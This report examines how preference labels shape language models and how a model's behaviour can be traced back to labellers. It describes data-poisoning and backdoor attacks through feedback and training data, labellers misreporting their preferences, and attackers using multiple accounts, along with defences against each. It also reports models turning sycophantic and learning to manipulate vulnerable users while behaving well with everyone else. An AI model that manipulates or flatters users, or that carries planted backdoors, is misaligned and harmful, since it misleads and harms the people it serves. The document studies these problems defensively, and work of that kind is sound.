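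### From labels to labellers

Min and colleagues calculated influence for single pairs. With an identifier for each labeller, a developer could add up the scores of all the labels one person gave:

$$S_a = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{labels from } a} I_i$$

This step is inferred from the formula, and their experiments did not test it. It is reasonable for small changes in weight, because the formula treats each label's effect as separate and additive. Dividing the total by the number of pairs in the dataset estimates how much the loss on the targets would fall if that person's labels were removed.

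Labellers can rank differently by total influence than by average influence per label. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, suppose one labeller gave 200 labels with an average influence of +0.2, and another gave 20 labels with an average of +1. Their totals are +40 and +20, so removing the first labeller's labels would lower the loss on the targets by about 0.004, and removing the second's would lower it by about 0.002. A developer who wants to repair the model should start with the first labeller's work, though the second is the one to talk to about a possible misunderstanding of the instructions.

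Such totals could mislead. A person whose labels help on some prompts and harm on others could have a total near zero. Someone who happened to receive difficult prompts could look careless, so a fair comparison needs people who judged similar pairs. Adding up thousands of scores to estimate the effect of removing a whole community also applies a formula meant for tiny changes to a large one, so the developer would have to confirm the result by training again without those labels.

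PRISM and Community Alignment could support this analysis, but HH-RLHF couldn't because it has no labeller identifiers. Community Alignment's shared prompts would also allow comparisons between people who saw the same answers.

### Changing labels and retraining

An influence score predicts what would happen if the labels were different. A developer can also measure the effect directly by changing the labels and retraining the model. Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 LMArena votes that most clearly favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal. This raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's safety accuracy from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, with no measurable loss on other skills. Accuracy rose as they reversed more labels.

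This is stronger evidence than a correlation between the votes and the model's behaviour. Before the experiment, the reward model might have been unsafe for some other reason. For example, the language model it started from might have had the same tendency, or it might have learned to score long answers higher, and refusals are usually short. Reversing the labels left the starting model, the prompts and the answers the same, so a rise of 37 points is hard to explain by anything except the labels. The steady improvement as more labels changed also makes a lucky training run unlikely.

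The result doesn't show how much of the original problem came from those 1,000 votes. Reversing a label both removes a vote for the unsafe answer and adds one for the refusal. The reward model might have improved even if the original votes had done little harm, because it now had 1,000 clear examples of good refusals. Deleting the same pairs instead and retraining would separate the two effects. Because the team selected pairs by their content, the experiment traces the behaviour to a kind of vote rather than to particular voters. The 1,000 votes could have come from 1,000 visitors or from a few very active ones, and LMArena's anonymised identifiers could help show which.

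The same reversals affected LMArena's public ranking more directly, since it is calculated from the votes without training a model. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings with the 1,000 labels reversed, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Min and colleagues also used influence scores to choose labels to change before retraining the reward model. In the data with planted flattery, they reversed the 6.26% of labels that looked most harmful. The model's accuracy rose from 55.6% to 71.9% on pairs where people had preferred the less flattering answer, but fell from 74% to 68% on pairs where they had preferred the more flattering one. A model trained on the data before flattery was planted scored 62.6% and 74%, so the correction did more than undo the planted labels. Min and colleagues suggest that it also removed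 flattery that was already in the data. It may equally have trained the model to underrate flattering answers that were better.

(Their equivalent test for length is difficult to interpret. Even the model trained on unaltered labels was right only 49% of the time across the long and short target sets together, which is no better than guessing.)

### Leaving labellers out

A developer can also train with and without some of the labels. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) did this in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* for PRISM and for the English conversations in a balanced part of Community Alignment, which came from about 770 people in India and the United States.

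For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the labellers. Each person's labels were present for 20 of the models and absent for the other 5. The team then calculated each pair's counterfactual memorisation:

$$\text{CM} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{chosen answer wins}) \mid \text{pair included}\big]}_{\text{average over 20 models}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{chosen answer wins}) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]}_{\text{average over 5 models}}$$

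Here are three made-up pairs:

| Pair | Included | Held out | CM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear, detailed answer beats a useless one | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| A one-word answer beats a long one | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Two answers that are almost the same | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The models can predict the first choice from other people's labels alone. They get the second right only after training on it, so they have memorised it. They learn little about the third whether or not they train on it. Because a low CM can mean that the models predict a choice well without training on it or that they fail to learn it at all, Verhoeven and colleagues also examined the two averages separately.

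They put all of each person's labels in either the training set or the test set. A random split of pairs would have put some of a person's choices in each, and a reward model could then have done well on the test by learning that person's habits. OpenAI likewise tested InstructGPT's reward models on a group of contractors whose labels it had not used in training.

To find out which pairs the models memorised, the team described each pair by dozens of features, including length, emotion, refusals and facts about the labeller. They trained a small neural network to predict the memorisation scores from these features and estimated how much each feature contributed. The network explained 39% of the variation in these scores for PRISM and 33% for Community Alignment.

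In PRISM, the most important feature was which of the 21 language models had written each answer. The reward models were not given the language models' names, but they apparently recognised their styles and learned which ones usually won. They then had to memorise cases where a labeller preferred an answer from a generally less popular model. They also had to memorise cases where labellers chose refusals, while choices of compliant answers were easy to predict. The reward models therefore depended partly on which language models wrote the answers, as well as on who judged them.

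### Education or recruitment?

In Community Alignment, facts about the labeller were the second most important kind of feature. Most of that importance came from labellers with no education beyond secondary school. Reward models that hadn't trained on these people's labels were much worse at predicting their choices.

This looks like evidence that less educated people want different things from a chatbot. But Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these labellers and the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. The clearest difference was when they joined. The second of the dataset's two recruitment waves was meant to bring in more people with less education. The table gives the share of all labellers in each category, with rounded figures:

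| | At most secondary school | Some further education | Degree or other qualification after school |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 2% | 6% | 79% |
| Second wave | 13% | 1% | None |

The labellers with only secondary education were almost all the same people as those in the second wave, so a regression can't separate the effect of education from that of the wave. Any difference between the waves would look like a difference in education. The second wave may have come through other recruiters, worked at a different time or followed slightly different procedures.

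The labellers who break the pattern can help separate the effect of education from that of recruitment wave. Of about 770 labellers, roughly 15 with only secondary education joined in the first wave, and about eight with more education joined in the second. If those 15 people's choices were as hard to predict as the second wave's, education would be the better explanation, but 15 people are too few for a reliable answer. The organisers could have avoided the problem by recruiting people of every education level in both waves.

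Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised the group's trait through its prompts and preferences. The models may instead have memorised individual choices, as the toxicity and politeness models in Orlikowski and colleagues' study seem to have done. When a person's labels were held out, most other members of the same group remained in the training data. If the models had learned a shared preference from those members, they should have been able to apply it to the missing person, but they failed to do so.

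The researchers chose whose labels to leave out, so the drop in accuracy was caused by the absence of those labels. The link between that drop and education or recruitment comes from the regression, and Verhoeven and colleagues say that it is an association rather than a cause. The individual scores are noisy because there were only five held-out models per pair, although a smaller run on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results to the main run, which used a 1-billion-parameter model.

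Counterfactual memorisation measures how a label affects the reward model's score for that same pair, not how it affects answers to new prompts. To trace a behaviour to a community, a developer would train several models with all of that community's labels and several with none of them, then test both sets on the same new prompts.

### Cost, records and proof

| Method | Computing cost | Records needed | What it can show |
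|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | One trained reward model and about 11 hours of gradient calculations for 100,000 pairs | Prompts, answers and choices; identifiers to add up scores by labeller | Which labels probably make the model better or worse on chosen targets |
| Reversing labels | One training run on the original labels and one for each altered version | Prompts, answers and choices; identifiers to select one person's or group's labels | That changing a set of labels changes the model |
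| Leaving labellers out | 25 training runs per dataset in Verhoeven and colleagues' study | Identifiers; recruitment and background data to explain the result | How far predictions of a person's choices depend on training on them |

The methods work well together because influence functions can narrow thousands of labels to a short list with little computation, and retraining can then test that list. But more computation can't make up for missing records. Verhoeven and colleagues needed identifiers to keep each person's labels together, and without a record of the recruitment wave, they would probably have attributed the result to education.

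### From reward models to language models

All the results so far concern reward models. A reward model that scores unsafe answers highly doesn't always produce an unsafe chatbot, because the language model may rarely write such answers before fine-tuning, and the penalty for drifting from its starting point limits how far it can move towards them. Fine-tuning against the reward model could also amplify a flaw in the labels, if the language model learns a style that the reward model overrates.

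DPO makes the connection easier to test because it trains the language model directly on the pairs. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, began with a fault that appeared when the open model OLMo 2 7B went through DPO. The model started to comply with certain harmful requests that it had previously refused. The method works as follows:

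1. Record the model's average internal activity when it shows the behaviour after DPO, and subtract the activity from before DPO. The difference is a direction that represents the change.
2. For each training pair, subtract the activity on the rejected answer from the activity on the preferred one.
3. Rank the pairs by how closely their direction matches the first.
4. Remove the pairs at the top of the ranking and train again.

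Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that removing the top 30,000 pairs eliminated 63% of the behaviour. The method failed when they then applied it to another fault in the newer OLMo 3 7B.

This fault was giving in to users. The researchers asked factual questions that the model could answer correctly, then objected with one of 11 challenges, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that it admit its mistake. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards. Removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 training pairs made no difference.

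Reading the pairs wouldn't have revealed the cause either. Only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in. An AI judge found that 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with the user's stance. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was usually the rejected one.

The explanation lay in which model had written each answer. For nearly half the pairs, OLMo's developers had always preferred an answer from the large model Qwen3-32B to one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. Training on the same pairs with the labels reversed lowered that rate to 0.6%.

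Blank and colleagues also trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The log ratio of the two writers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. They conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. The data also contained far more pairs than needed, since a random 75,000 of the rule-labelled pairs produced the full effect, so removing 60,000 pairs could have failed even if some pairs contributed more than others.

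No people chose between these answers, so the experiment is not direct evidence about human labellers. It does show that a behaviour can be easy to trace to a source even when it is impossible to trace to particular pairs. Anyone with a record of which model wrote each answer could have found the cause, but someone without that record would probably have missed it even after reading all 260,000 pairs carefully.

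Some tests on demonstrations, where a model learns to imitate good answers, had similarly mixed results. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to remove behaviours from a version of OLMo 3 by deleting the documents that seemed responsible. For most behaviours, none of the methods did better than deleting documents at random. For example, deleting the 10% of documents ranked as most responsible didn't make the model tell users any less often that their feelings were valid, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and a word like "feeling".

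*Concept Influence* had more success with the OpenAssistant volunteers' conversations. Training on all of them made a 7-billion-parameter model better at following instructions but slightly increased its harmful answers. Training on only the 5% that a filter ranked as safest improved instruction-following as much, with less harm. In this test, the volunteers affected the model through the messages they wrote, not through the rankings they gave, and the filter ignored who wrote each message.

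Goodfire's *predictive data debugging* reports a method that can also trace behaviours to preference data before training begins. It predicts from the dataset which behaviours DPO will strengthen or weaken, then finds the pairs responsible for each. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in what the model learned. The method could help find faults that nobody thought to look for, which influence functions with hand-picked targets would miss.

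Very few of these tests use human labellers. Ali and colleagues followed people's ratings through to finished language models, but they compared demographic groups and didn't trace any behaviour to an individual person or pair. *Users as Annotators* (2025) comes closer to individuals by estimating how attentive each user is when choosing between two answers. It drops the labels of users below a threshold, trains a language model on the rest with DPO, and measures how often its answers beat the original model's. Setting the threshold low lets in careless labels, and setting it high leaves too few labels to learn from.

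The study also compares its filter with an ideal one that uses each user's true attentiveness, which researchers can know only if they simulate the users. The filter fell further behind the ideal when the two models that wrote the answers were more evenly matched. Careful users then split their votes too, so their choices look more like random clicks. A developer who used such a filter on a real community could mistake people with unusual preferences for inattentive ones.

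## How much can a few labellers change a model?

A large number of labels dilutes any one person's influence when everyone judges the same thing, but less so when one person votes on a subject that hardly anyone else has rated. Developers who train on feedback from a large public often assume that this dilution occurs.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 honest labels and 100 dishonest ones that favour a false answer to one question. If all the labels concerned that question, the false answer would win 1% of them, and the Bradley-Terry model would put its score 4.6 points below the true answer's. But if only 20 of the honest labels concern it, the false answer wins 100 of 120 comparisons and scores 1.6 points above the true one. The other 9,980 labels are about recipes, code and travel, and hardly affect the result. (A real reward model carries over some of what it learns from one question to another,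 so the contrast would be less stark.)

### Malicious votes from an ordinary account

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one dishonest user could teach a model false claims through its feedback buttons. Earlier attackers usually had more control. For example, in *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) wrote their own answers, added poisoned pairs equal to 1–5% of two public preference datasets, and got models to praise or criticise a chosen company or group.

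Hillel and colleagues mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, a 7-billion-parameter model, and trained it with KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. Each main experiment had 2,000 training examples, of which 10% were malicious feedback and the rest came from a public preference dataset. In one version, the researchers put false answers directly into the training data. In the others, they simulated an ordinary user, who can only write prompts and vote on the model's replies.

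They then tested the model in two ways. It either chose between a true and a false option or answered in its own words.

| What the attacker promoted | What the attacker controlled | False option chosen | False or insecure open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about made-up creatures | The training data | 97% | 93% |
| Facts about made-up creatures | Prompts and votes | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts | Model kept to its earlier answers |
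| False financial news | Prompts and votes | 80.7% | Model kept to its earlier answers |
| Insecure code | Prompts and votes | 53% | 60% |

Training raised the rate at which the model chose false claims about made-up creatures from 5% to 51%, which is a large change. For the financial news, the rate was already 34% before training. A model that picked at random would choose the false option half the time, so 51% doesn't show a firmly held false belief.

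Training on the directly planted data barely changed the model's general ability. Its score on a short version of the MMLU knowledge test fell from 63.2 to 62.9, so a developer who checked only scores like these would have noticed nothing unusual.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to state a false claim unprompted. On the creatures and the financial news, the model kept giving its earlier answers after training on datasets of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of them were malicious. With 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, false claims appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to promote, perhaps because the model could already write it. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model has already learned is easier than overriding it.

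The training method also mattered. With DPO, the researchers report an effect of 11% in the two-option tests and 5% in open-ended answers. They call this comparable to the KTO results, but both figures are far below 51%. They attacked only models they had trained themselves, and acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test.

### Does the number matter, or the share?

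A determined person could cast 200 dishonest votes in an afternoon. Those votes would be 10% of the data only if the developer trained on 2,000 examples, which is plausible for a small open project but not for a large company. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in a thousand of them rated one answer a week, they would produce 500,000 ratings a week, and 200 votes would be 0.04% of one week's total.

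Some evidence suggests that malicious examples can influence a model even when they make up a small share of its feedback. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 malicious examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose false financial news 73% of the time. They suggest that the malicious examples all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback mostly pushes it in directions unrelated to the false claim. However, the test gave the model only two options, and 1% is a far larger share of the feedback than one person could contribute at a big company.

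Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested much smaller shares of poisoned data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted documents in pretraining data to teach models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked with 250 documents for every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. One hundred documents weren't enough. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to a similar attack.

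These attackers wrote the training text themselves and linked the bad behaviour to a special phrase, a link that ordinary data rarely contradicts. Someone who can only vote has much less control, so 250 is not an estimate of how many votes it would take to corrupt a chatbot.

Adding clean data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers from a copy of itself instructed to answer only in German. Every prompt included the name Michael, and no list contained any German. The tuned model never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists from a copy without those instructions, for prompts with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

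Clarke and colleagues argue that the first dataset didn't show whether the trait was tied to the task or to the name. The clean lists showed that the same task could come without the trait, so the trait had to be tied to the name. This experiment used imitation rather than preference labels, and the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. But the result is a reason not to assume that more honest data always helps.

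Theoretical results are less alarming when the attacker has a larger aim. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied an attacker who adds preference pairs to force a model's whole behaviour close to a chosen target. The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the existing dataset, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) describes the relationship as linear. The attacker's goal may explain why this differs from the results for planting a single claim, which requires outweighing only the few labels that bear on it rather than honest labels on every subject.

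### When exaggeration pays

A labeller doesn't have to promote falsehoods to gain influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that pooled training can reward people for misreporting their preferences, and training that keeps labellers separate can do the same. Here is a case adapted from Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. One labeller cares only about humour and another only about detail:

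| | Humour | Detail | Total if both are honest | Total if the first labeller exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The developer estimates how much each person values each answer, adds up the values and trains the model to give the answer with the higher total. If both labellers are honest, answer A wins. But suppose the first labeller pretends to dislike detail as much as they like humour. Answer A then appears worthless to them, so its total drops to 0.5 and answer B wins. The first labeller gets a value of 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second gets nothing.

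Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a single labeller who lies about their preferences can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group as a whole. Max-min training, which serves the worst-off group, is also open to manipulation. With $k$ labellers, no method that removes every incentive to lie can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable total benefit.

One proposed compromise estimates each labeller's weights separately and takes the median for each quality. If four people's weights for detail are 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1.2 and a fifth claims −50, the average is −9.16 but the median is 1. Under some further assumptions, people then have little to gain from lying, and even less as each person labels more pairs. The evidence is a mathematical proof for simple reward functions, not a test on a language model.

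### Flattery without malice

Feedback can skew a model even if nobody intends it to. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

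The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part" in the episode once combined with the others. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

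OpenAI didn't quantify how much the thumbs-up signal contributed to the problem, and it didn't describe a comparison with a version trained without the signal. The episode is therefore good evidence that a developer can misjudge how several rewards will combine, but weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up ratings alone.

User feedback also helped the update pass its checks. Before release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by measures that included their thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. If people tend to reward flattery, asking more of them to rate the model won't reveal the problem.

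In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and was revising how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its later account, it said it would change its review process by adding tests for sycophancy, treating behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes letting volunteers try a model early. It did not say it had stopped using thumbs ratings.

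Many users may have contributed to that shift, but a small group can also change how a model treats that group. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A developer who reviewed conversations from 50 random users would have a 36% chance of seeing none with vulnerable users.

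Users can also reward harmful answers because they wanted them, as some of LMArena's visitors seem to have done. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a case from real chat logs in which someone praised a model for answers it gave after a jailbreak. A developer who trained on that praise would reinforce this behaviour for all users.

### Defences that depend on knowing the labeller

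A developer who can tell which account gave each vote has several possible defences. The studies discussed here tested only some of them:

| Defence | How it would help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the votes that count from each account | With a limit of five, 100 malicious votes would take 20 accounts | None of these studies tested it |
| Hold back votes from new accounts | An attacker would have to prepare accounts in advance | None of these studies tested it |
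| Compare independent labellers or groups | A claim that only one group supports would stand out | A proof for the median of individual labellers |
| Judge each vote by the account's whole record | Repeated bad votes are easier to spot than single ones | Tests on a small safety classifier |
| Remove a suspect source and retrain | The source's direct influence would disappear | Tests on the same classifier, removing whole users |

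Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta ran the tests in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They trained a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 messages, about ten per simulated user. Half the users were honest, and the rest were trolls who usually gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

The team looked for suspicious labels by training the classifier on part of the data and comparing its predictions with the labels in the rest. The team could then remove individual labels that disagreed with the predictions, remove every user with too many disagreements, or do both. The table gives the final classifier's error rates. In the last column, the trolls sent only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and marked them all as safe.

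| Method | No trolls | Trolls who give wrong labels | Trolls who mark subtle unsafe messages as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove all troll data, with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Judging both the label and the user worked best against ordinary trolls. Removing whole users did worse than removing single labels, partly because even trolls gave some correct labels. Against the trolls in the last column, all three filters produced a worse classifier than using no defence. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the classifier could not learn that those labels were wrong.

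In a second test, on conversations from Meta's public chatbot BlenderBot 3, considering a person's other messages also made bad messages easier to identify. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a plan to filter training data by user for this reason.

These tests are encouraging, but judging safety is very different from labelling preferences. Whether a message is safe often has a fairly clear answer, while preferences differ from person to person, so a filter could remove people with unusual tastes and push the model further towards the majority. Comparing groups has the same weakness, because a minority's sincere view would stand out as much as a planted claim.

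Removing a source works best if the developer retrains on everything else and compares the new model with the original. Testing the suspect data alone could miss the problem, since Clarke and colleagues' poisoned lists seemed harmless until the team combined them with clean ones. Developers can also keep sources apart from the start. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a reward model trained on clean data to choose among a poisoned model's answers, and it picked few of the answers the attacker wanted unless those answers made up most of the choices. They recommend getting the reward model's labels from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the language model's training data.

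Some defences need no information about labellers. Influence functions can flag suspect labels if the developer already has examples of the fault. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, instead remove the pairs whose labels would do the most damage if someone had reversed them. In the simplified models they analyse, a reversed label shifts training by an amount that depends only on how different the two answers are:

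$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert \psi(x, y_w) - \psi(x, y_l)\rVert$$

Here $\psi$ turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers. Swapping the winner and loser doesn't change $s_i$, so the developer can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. If at most $K$ labels could be false, the developer drops the $K$ pairs with the highest scores or gives high-scoring pairs less weight.

Tests on three preference datasets, including Reddit votes and Anthropic's dialogue data, suggest that dropping pairs helps most when the attacker has targeted high-scoring ones. But the developer also loses honest labels and has to guess $K$. The method also assumes that the attacker reverses labels on existing pairs, whereas the user in Hillel and colleagues' experiments writes new prompts.

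### One person with many accounts

An account identifier shows which votes came from the same account, but one person can open many accounts. In the example with the median, four honest people outweighed one who claimed a weight of −50. If that person had five accounts, they would hold five of the nine votes and the median would be −50. Limits per account and delays for new accounts would make this slower and harder, but a patient attacker could still open accounts early and vote normally for a while before attacking.

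Judging an account by its record also requires enough votes from that account. Ju and colleagues had about ten labels from each user. LMArena's 2023 release has about 2.5 votes per IP address, so many visitors leave almost no record. If the developer removes a person's votes, that person can return under another name.

Requiring a phone number or payment would make extra accounts harder to create, but it would also put off people who want to vote anonymously. Even then, a developer who sees 50 accounts vote the same way on an obscure subject can't tell from the votes whether the accounts belong to one person or to 50 community members who agree. Removing the accounts could therefore either stop an attack or silence the community.

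## What is recorded about labellers, and what should be?

Developers need records of who labelled what to reweight groups, trace a fault to its labels and spot dishonest accounts. They may be keeping such records privately. The largest companies publicly described their labellers in some detail in 2022 and 2023 but have disclosed little since.

### What developers publish

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, examined the papers, technical reports and system cards for six model families from five companies. Chalkidis asked ten questions about each family, including how the company recruited and prepared its labellers, and graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete). The table shows what these documents disclose about labellers.

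| Model family | Recruitment | Who the labellers were | Instructions and screening | Later versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | Upwork and Scale AI | About 40 people; 53% Southeast Asian, 17% American; 75% under 35 | Full guidelines published; screened for agreement with the researchers | Nothing further from GPT-4 onwards |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Mechanical Turk, then Upwork | All in the US; 68% White; over 70% with a degree | Excerpts published; no screening for agreement | A general statement that data platforms manage the workers |
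| Llama (Meta) | Not given | Not given | Tests of reading, writing and understanding of the guidelines | A mention of data from vendors |
| Gemini (Google) | Not given | Diversity considered in "certain" data projects; no figures | Not given | Nothing further |
| Gemma (Google) | Not given | Not given | Not given | Nothing further |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Not given | Not given | A list of labelling criteria for Qwen 2.5 | Nothing further |

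OpenAI selected early labellers who agreed with its researchers, while Anthropic mostly let its early labellers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. If these details weren't recorded, a reader couldn't tell whether a label reflected the company's standard or the labeller's own.

Xu and colleagues cite this survey as showing that major developers "virtually stopped" reporting on labellers' backgrounds and training after 2022. That date is slightly too early, because Meta described its screening tests in July 2023. However, those tests may have applied only to people who wrote demonstrations, and Meta did not report the number of labellers or any demographic data.

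Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the decline besides commercial secrecy. Newer documents focus on reasoning, images and tool use, and companies may have had little new to report about a familiar method. AI feedback has also replaced much of the human labelling.

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from a university centre that scores AI companies on disclosure, gives a point for labour practices if a company states just three things: what its data workers earn, which countries supply at least a quarter of them, and what protections they have. Anthropic scored 0 on this question and on those about its sources of human data and its instructions. It told the centre that it uses internal teams and outside vendors, and that further details are proprietary. It has published wellbeing standards for its vendors, but not what their workers are paid. The instructions from its early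 research are also public, but the centre couldn't tell whether Anthropic still uses them.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the data used to train each general-purpose model they offer in the EU. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

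Companies must follow a template, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, so preference labels are within its scope. But the form has no separate section for them, and the detail required depends on where they came from:

| Source of the judgement | Section of the template | What the company must provide |
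|---|---|---|
| Users of its products | User data | A yes or no, the type of data, and a general description of the products |
| An AI judge | Synthetic data | The names of any general-purpose models on the market that it used, and information about other models |
| People it commissioned | Other sources | A narrative description |

A company therefore has to name an AI judge that is on the market, but it doesn't have to state how many people judged its model's answers, where they live or what instructions they had. The form covers demographic characteristics of the training data, but only where the information is relevant and readily available.

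The European Commission had reasons to ask for more information about labellers. It wanted the summaries to help other companies assess the diversity of the data and to help researchers study a model's limitations, and knowing who the labellers were would help with both. But it also wanted to protect trade secrets, including exactly how companies select data and train models.

The completed forms contain very little about labellers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states, in its entry on other sources, that OpenAI and its vendors create data to improve the model on many tasks. The entry's one example is work by "experienced professionals" on data about knowledge work. The document doesn't mention preference labels.

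Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" as training material. It also states that Anthropic may train on chats when users send feedback, for example through the thumbs buttons, and on data from employees' use of internal models. But the only entry under other sources, where commissioned human labels belong, is for physical texts that Anthropic acquired, so a reader cannot tell who supplied the preference data.

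More companies now publish summaries of their training content. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only four summaries and one similar document from Microsoft, and none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, had found 39 by the start of enforcement (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, with summaries still missing for 46 models.

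The lab gives the GPT-6 Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the Claude Opus 5 summary a C and a D+. It bases these grades on the template, so a company could probably get top marks without saying how many labellers it used, where they were or what instructions they received.

California also has a training-data law, which requires a "high-level summary". PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions with few details of particular datasets. Such descriptions can't show who labelled a particular set of preferences.

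### The people who do the work

AI companies still use human raters, even as the use of AI feedback grows. Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (September 2026) that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to judge ChatGPT's replies to real users. Cox had seen internal instructions, user prompts and the rating system. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

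The contractors read a user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several replies. The dashboard sometimes also shows a summary of the user's earlier activity, which can include where the user lives.

The prompt and the judgement come from different people. Suppose a user describes a headache and asks, "Is this normal?" One contractor may think the user wants reassurance, and another that the user wants to know whether to see a doctor. They could prefer different replies even if they agree on what makes a good one. A standard preference pair doesn't include their interpretations. If OpenAI keeps the contractors' summaries with their ratings, it can check whether contractors disagreed because they read the prompt differently.

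Separating the roles of user and labeller may also have an advantage, because a contractor who reads a flattering reply isn't the person being flattered. The documents Cox saw show contractors working to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. But a contractor can't know whether a reply's advice worked, which the user may find out later.

Working conditions can affect the judgements too. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the US union Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour. Two-thirds of those surveyed spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. Two other findings matter more for label quality. Of those surveyed, 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks they weren't adequately trained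 for, and more than half of those who worked to an estimated time felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

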